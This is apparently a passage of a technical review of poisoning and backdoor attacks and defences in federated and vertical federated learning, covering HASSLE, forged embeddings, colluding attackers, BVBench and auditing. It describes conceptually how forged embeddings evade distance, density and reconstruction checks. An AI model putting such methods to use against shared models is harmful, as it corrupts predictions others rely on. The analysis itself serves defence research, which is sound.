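An attacker who can register fake accounts may control most of the participants. Charikar and colleagues showed that a server can still learn something in this case through list-decodable learning, which returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth.

Suppose 20 of 100 participants are honest and report values near 20. The other 80 can form at most four more groups of the same size, say around 0, 10, 30 and 40. The server can't tell which group is honest, but it can return a list of all five values. If the honest share is α, the list needs roughly 1/α entries, or somewhat more for harder problems. The error also grows as α shrinks. When the server estimates an average, the error bound is proportional to 1/√α, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound is about twice as large when 5 per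 cent of participants are honest as when 20 per cent are.

A small amount of trusted data can then be enough to pick the right entry. For example, one verified value of 19 would point to the group around 20. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model and estimate that choosing among m entries takes a number of verified examples proportional to log m. This is far fewer than training a model would take, because the untrusted data have already narrowed the choice to those m entries.

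*LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to federated learning without trusted data on the server. The server keeps a fixed-length list of models. In each round it sends a randomly chosen model to a randomly chosen participant and adds the updated version to the list. Every participant then votes for the model with the lowest loss on its own data, and the server drops the model with the fewest votes. If 30 per cent of participants are honest, a list of three is long enough, because there are four models at the time of the vote and the least popular gets at most 25 per cent of the votes. A model that all honest participants vote for therefore stays on the list.

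Progress is slow because a round is sure to help only if the server picks both an honest participant and the best model. With these numbers, that happens in one round out of ten. The convergence proof also assumes that all participants' data come from the same distribution. Hospitals with different patients might split their votes, and the attackers could then eliminate every good model. At the end, each honest participant chooses a model from the list by testing the models on its own records. A backdoored model with normal accuracy could pass that test.

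Other methods keep trusted data on the server and use them in every round. *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) presents BANT, in which the server measures how each participant's gradient would change the loss on its trusted examples. Suppose the loss is 0.80, and the gradients from three participants would change it to 0.75, 0.78 and 0.95. The improvements are 0.05, 0.02 and none, and dividing each by their total gives new weights of 5/7, 2/7 and 0. The server blends these with the previous weights so that one unlucky batch doesn't exclude an honest participant for long.

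BANT's convergence theorem requires only one honest participant. *FedGreed* (2025) makes a similar assumption and notes that the server can formally count as a trusted participant if it trains on its own trusted data. This makes the requirement easy to meet but leaves open what the other participants contribute.

The BANT theorem bounds the harm that attackers can do, but it doesn't show that honest participants improve the model. Two errors remain in its bound however long training lasts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of trusted examples, and the other depends on how much participants' data differ. A server that trained only on its trusted examples would face the same two kinds of error. Honest participants may well improve the model in practice, but a hospital whose unusual patients are missing from the trusted examples could receive little weight, because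 its gradients may not reduce the loss that the server measures.

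## Poisoned embeddings that look genuine

LR-BA, the attack that often got past CoPur, showed that an attacker can make the model classify a dog as an airplane by sending an embedding that closely resembles an ordinary airplane embedding. Such an embedding can get past many defences at once, whereas researchers built each of the adaptive attacks on VFLIP and HealSplit to get past one particular defence.

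### Ordinary alone, wrong in combination

Distance tests flag embeddings far from the centre of the population, density tests flag those with few close neighbours, and reconstruction tests flag those that an autoencoder reproduces badly. A server that applies these tests to one participant at a time compares each embedding with those the participant usually sends. If a tenth of all samples are airplanes, a typical airplane embedding has thousands of close neighbours, and the autoencoder has trained on them.

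A forged embedding can look more normal than most honest ones, since honest data include odd and borderline cases. When He and Chang tested their attack, HASSLE, on ImageNette, the forged embeddings had an average reconstruction error of 0.03, compared with 0.10 for the whole population, and were slightly closer to the centre. A threshold low enough to catch them would also have flagged a large share of honest embeddings.

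Comparing participants' embeddings, as VFLIP does, can still expose the forgery, but only if the other participants' data reveal the class and honest participants' embeddings rarely conflict.

During training, the server can also check embeddings against their labels, as Shui and colleagues do. But an attacker who sends airplane-like embeddings only for real airplanes may pass that check too. The server can't run the check at prediction time because it has no labels then.

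### Looking normal and still winning

A typical embedding usually has only typical influence, so the honest participants may outweigh it. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, defined the opposite extreme, an adversarial dominating input. This is an input x* from the attacker for which

Var f(x*, x_B) ≤ ε

where f is the joint model's output, x_B stands for the other participants' data, the variance is over everything they might send, and ε is a small number. The output then hardly changes whatever the others send. An ordinary adversarial example, by contrast, may fool the model for one customer and fail for the next. Pang and colleagues point out a financial motive too. Participants often receive payment according to how much their data contributed to a prediction, so an attacker who dominates it also takes the others' share.

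In HASSLE (July 2025), the attacker gains influence over the top model during training. It knows its own features, the number of classes and one training sample from the target class, but not the top model or anyone else's data. It uses the server's gradients to find more samples from that class, then sends a forged embedding for them and keeps adjusting it, so that the top model learns to associate the forgery with the target label. The attacker also trains its bottom model on its own unlabelled data beforehand, which makes its embeddings more informative from the start and leads the top model to rely on them more.

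He and Chang compared HASSLE with plain imitation, in which the attacker sends a genuine target-class embedding at prediction time and does nothing during training. The table gives attack success in per cent. The Income dataset contains census records.

| Dataset | Imitation, 2 parties | Imitation, 4 parties | HASSLE, 2 parties | HASSLE, 4 parties | HASSLE against VFLIP, 2 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
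| CIFAR-10 | 44.9 | 13.9 | 99.6 | 67.0 | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.2 | 4.0 | 86.3 | 47.3 | 2.5 |
| ImageNette | 74.4 | 5.0 | 99.8 | 93.9 | 92.5 |
| NUS-WIDE | 14.6 | 1.4 | over 99 | 97.3 | 89.1 |
| Income | 6.1 | 26.7 | 100 | 100 | 76.7 |

Plain imitation almost stopped working on the image datasets once there were three honest parties. The 13.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 is close to the 10 per cent of test images that belong to the target class, and the measure seems to include those images. HASSLE remained effective, though it weakened on the two CIFAR datasets.

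The results against VFLIP are mixed, but its published voting rule has no effect with only two participants. Unless He and Chang changed that rule, the results measure only how much of the forgery survived the final reconstruction, which was nearly all of it on ImageNette. A fairer test would use four participants, where the vote can work and HASSLE is still strong.

They also tried seven other defences, including adding noise to the gradients, adding noise to the embeddings, pruning and outlier tests. None worked on every dataset without a large loss of accuracy. For example, pruning 50 neurons from the top model cut HASSLE's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 4.3 per cent, but accuracy fell to 44.2 per cent.

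### Enlarging the forgery

*Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that does not interfere with training. The attacker follows the protocol and records its own embeddings. At prediction time, it replaces an honest embedding with one based on the average for the target class. The attack requires one labelled example from each class.

In most of the tests, four participants, one of them malicious, supplied features, and the server held only labels. The attack succeeded 94 per cent of the time on MNIST, 86 on Fashion-MNIST, 85 on CIFAR-10 and 89 on CINIC-10. Three older backdoor attacks, including VILLAIN, succeeded less than 12 per cent of the time on all four datasets. On Criteo, with three participants, every attack succeeded nearly every time.

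These rates are much higher than those for plain imitation because the attacker also enlarges the embedding to outweigh those of the honest participants, which makes it easier to notice. Liu and colleagues tested a server that records the largest embedding each participant sends near the end of training and replaces anything larger at prediction time. This cut the attack's success rate to 0.1 per cent on MNIST and 7 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, but only to 36 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 63 per cent on CINIC-10. Embeddings of complex images vary more in size, so the attacker has more room below the limit. A stricter limit, such as the size that 99 per cent of honest embeddings stay below, might catch more poisoned embeddings but also cause some false alarms.

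The attack also survived eight existing defences, but this is weak evidence that it is hard to detect. Most of them try to detect or prevent tampering during training, and this attack doesn't tamper with training. Pruning, for example, removes neurons that respond to a trigger, and this model has no such neurons.

None of the nine defences rebuilt embeddings or checked participants against each other. Liu and colleagues doubt that comparing participants would work, because participants may collude and their embeddings differ naturally. Neither point rules out VFLIP, since it doesn't need the embeddings to be alike and the attackers in this study don't collude. Its autoencoder would also train on clean data, because the attacker behaves honestly until the model is finished. The same kind of vote worked against LR-BA and might well work here, but nobody seems to have tested it.

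### When half the participants cooperate

*Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who pool their data. By default, five of the ten participants were malicious. The attackers knew the labels of 350 to 560 samples, fewer than 1 per cent of the total. They inferred more labels from their combined features, without using the server's gradients, and voted on which samples to poison. They then replaced their data for those samples with generated data resembling the target class and added a shared trigger.

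The tests covered MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and a 20-class version of CIFAR-100. Success rates on the first three were 95, 88 and 94 per cent. Coordination was essential when each attacker added its own small trigger. On MNIST, this version succeeded 74 per cent of the time with the vote and less than 1 per cent without it, though the 74 per cent figure varied widely between runs. Attacks tended to succeed more often when there were more attackers or when more of them could communicate directly.

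Lee and colleagues tested only one defence, adding noise to the gradients. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell only from 94 to 90 per cent, because the attackers don't need the gradients to infer labels. The noise also lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58 to 48 per cent, although they write that it has little effect.

This attack was not tested against a defence that reconstructs embeddings. VFLIP's vote would probably fail, because with ten participants it needs six votes against an attacker and only five participants are honest. But the attack has a large advantage because it controls half the participants, which is more than most defences are guaranteed to withstand.

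### The same attacks under common conditions

BVBench, the benchmark in which VFLIP did so badly, is part of Zhao and colleagues' broader argument that research overstates both the danger of backdoors in vertical learning and the protection that defences give. They ran the nine attacks on the five naturally divided datasets, and on CIFAR-10 for reference. They averaged results over classes so that results for common classes don't hide those for rare ones.

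Zhao and colleagues first argue that a participant may not even know what the task is or how many classes there are. They conclude that no existing attack is feasible under realistic assumptions. They base this on their definition of a realistic attacker, not on an experiment, and other researchers dispute the definition. Liu and colleagues think that partners usually discuss the goal and share a few examples before training. He and Chang suggest that an attacker could learn one label by colluding with a customer whom both companies serve. Since one label is easy to get, it would be unwise to rely on the attacker's ignorance, though an attacker is much less likely to know several hundred.

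Many attacks did badly even though the experiments gave each one the knowledge it requires. The table shows attack success in per cent, and the third column again shows what a useless model would score.

| Dataset | Parties, classes | One label for everything | Median of nine attacks | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 10 | 10.0 | 57.2 | 92.0 |
| Satellite | 16, 4 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 100.0 |
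| KUHAR | 2, 18 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 72.1 |
| PTB-XL | 3, 5 | 20.0 | 32.9 | 98.8 |
| Vehicle | 2, 3 | 33.3 | 89.6 | 96.2 |
| NUSWIDE | 5, 2 | 50.0 | 94.3 | 100.0 |

The typical attack achieved almost nothing on Satellite and KUHAR. VILLAIN reached only 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, far below its original results. It also lowered ordinary accuracy on KUHAR from 63 to 12 per cent. He and Chang also found that VILLAIN's method of inferring labels did little better than guessing, so its poor results here are probably not only due to a fault in the new implementation.

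But in the same table, at least one attack worked well on every dataset, and most attacks worked on the two datasets with the fewest classes. This matters because many business decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, have only two outcomes. On Satellite, nearly all attacks did best when the target was the most common class, so an average over targets understates the danger when an attacker wants a common outcome.

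The attacks were also unreliable. On Vehicle, the success rate of one attack, BAEVFL, fell from 100 per cent to zero from one epoch to the next and returned to 100 two epochs later. Another, LFBA, failed on Satellite even with perfect labels. This unreliability makes planning harder for an attacker, but an operator can't count on training to stop when the success rate is low.

On NUSWIDE, two attackers did better than one when they targeted the same label, but interfered with each other when they targeted different labels. Attacks on embeddings were generally more effective than attacks on raw data, whether the attacker supplied half of the top model's input or a sixteenth.

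Zhao and colleagues also found that effective attacks were easy to spot. They scored each embedding by its largest number and calculated how often a poisoned embedding looked more unusual than a clean one. This happened close to 100 per cent of the time for highly successful attacks, and 60 to 70 per cent of the time for attacks that succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. A server could therefore stop many of these attacks with a simple check.

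That finding doesn't extend to every forgery, because the score measures only size. The benchmark didn't include HASSLE, the triggerless attack or the cooperating attackers. We don't know whether HASSLE would stay effective under the benchmark's conditions, but if it did, this check would probably miss it, because HASSLE keeps its embeddings at an average size.

### How the defences fared

Like VFLIP, a defence called GBD blocked the attacker's label without restoring the right one. On Vehicle, GBD cut average attack success from 74 to 38 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected when an attack has no effect. But the score for correct predictions on triggered inputs was 32 per cent, slightly worse than the 36 per cent without a defence.

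The paper concludes that no defence restored predictions to near their normal level, but this overlooks the results on NUSWIDE. There, VFLMonitor raised the score on triggered inputs from 49 to 73 per cent, compared with 77 per cent on clean inputs. Normalising the size of embeddings raised it to 68 per cent, also with 77 per cent on clean inputs, which fits the finding that successful attacks send unusually large embeddings. On Vehicle, however, normalising left attack success unchanged at about 74 per cent.

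The benchmark also suggests that detecting disagreement and repairing it are separate problems. VFLIP detected attacks well on Vehicle, but its reconstruction ruined accuracy. Vehicle has only two parties, so Zhao and colleagues apparently used a different voting rule from the published one. On PTB-XL, detection was also poor. On Satellite, VFLIP cut attack success below 10 per cent for three target classes but raised it for the most common class, which would happen if it made the model predict that class for almost every input.

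The evidence supports the claim that researchers have overstated how well both attacks and defences work. But the failure of a typical attack gives an operator little reassurance when another succeeds on the same data, because the operator doesn't know which attack it will face. The benchmark took most of its settings for attacks and defences from the original papers or from CIFAR-10, so tuning could improve either, and an attacker might tune its attack before using it.

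### When the top model relies on the attacker

Suppose two classes are equally common. The bank's data alone indicate the right class for 95 per cent of customers, and everyone else's data together do so for 70 per cent, with independent errors. Even when everyone is honest, the two sources disagree about

0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.32

or 32 per cent of customers. The bank is right in 0.285/0.32, or 89 per cent, of those cases, so an accurate top model sides with the bank. A malicious bank can then decide any prediction by sending a typical embedding of the class it wants. If the server treated every disagreement as an attack, it would flag nearly a third of honest customers, and it would be right about only 70 per cent of customers if it always used the others' data instead.

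If the bank's data are right 70 per cent of the time and the others' 95 per cent, the sources disagree just as often, but the top model now relies more on the others' data, so the bank's forgery has little effect. Honest participants can correct less when the attacker has more predictive information.

In experiments, the triggerless attack succeeded far more often when the attacker had more influence over the top model. When all participants trained at the same low learning rate, the attack succeeded 51 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. When the attacker trained 100 times faster than the others, which made the top model rely on it more, success rose to 98 per cent. In a separate test, success fell from 85 to 2.5 per cent when the attacker trained 100 times more slowly than the others. On CINIC-10, success fell from 100 per cent when the attacker supplied all the features to 54 per cent when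 it was one of 32 participants.

HASSLE's success also depends on how the honest participants share the remaining information. On ImageNette, it succeeded 94 per cent of the time when four parties each held a quarter of the image. With two parties, it succeeded less than half the time when the attacker held under 30 per cent of the image and the one honest participant held the rest.

Most experiments divide the features evenly among participants, but according to *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), the division is uneven in about two thirds of real cases. Results from even splits therefore understate the danger from a participant with the most valuable data and overstate the danger from one whose data add little.

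A server can limit a participant's influence, but high influence isn't evidence of malice. HASSLE's preliminary training raised ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two points, and an honest participant might do the same. He and Chang restricted the size of the attacker's embeddings and of the top-model weights applied to them. This halved HASSLE's success on Income but barely affected it on NUS-WIDE, and accuracy fell slightly on most datasets. *Mixture of Predefined Experts* (2026) reports that a model built from several specialised networks reduced the effect of malicious or noisy participants by a factor of up to 25. Any such limit also restricts what an honest bank can contribute, including the bank in the example above, which has most of the useful information.

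Evidence from outside the embeddings avoids this conflict. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) describes VeFIA, which compares a sample of a participant's results with a trusted run of the same computation, so it doesn't matter how normal a forgery looks. On two image datasets, it detected tampering with more than 96 per cent probability once the attacker altered over 10 per cent of predictions. Rare tampering is harder to catch. If a bank forges one embedding in 100 and the server audits 100 at random, the chance of missing every forgery is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. The audit also can't detect false customer records, because it only repeats the computation.
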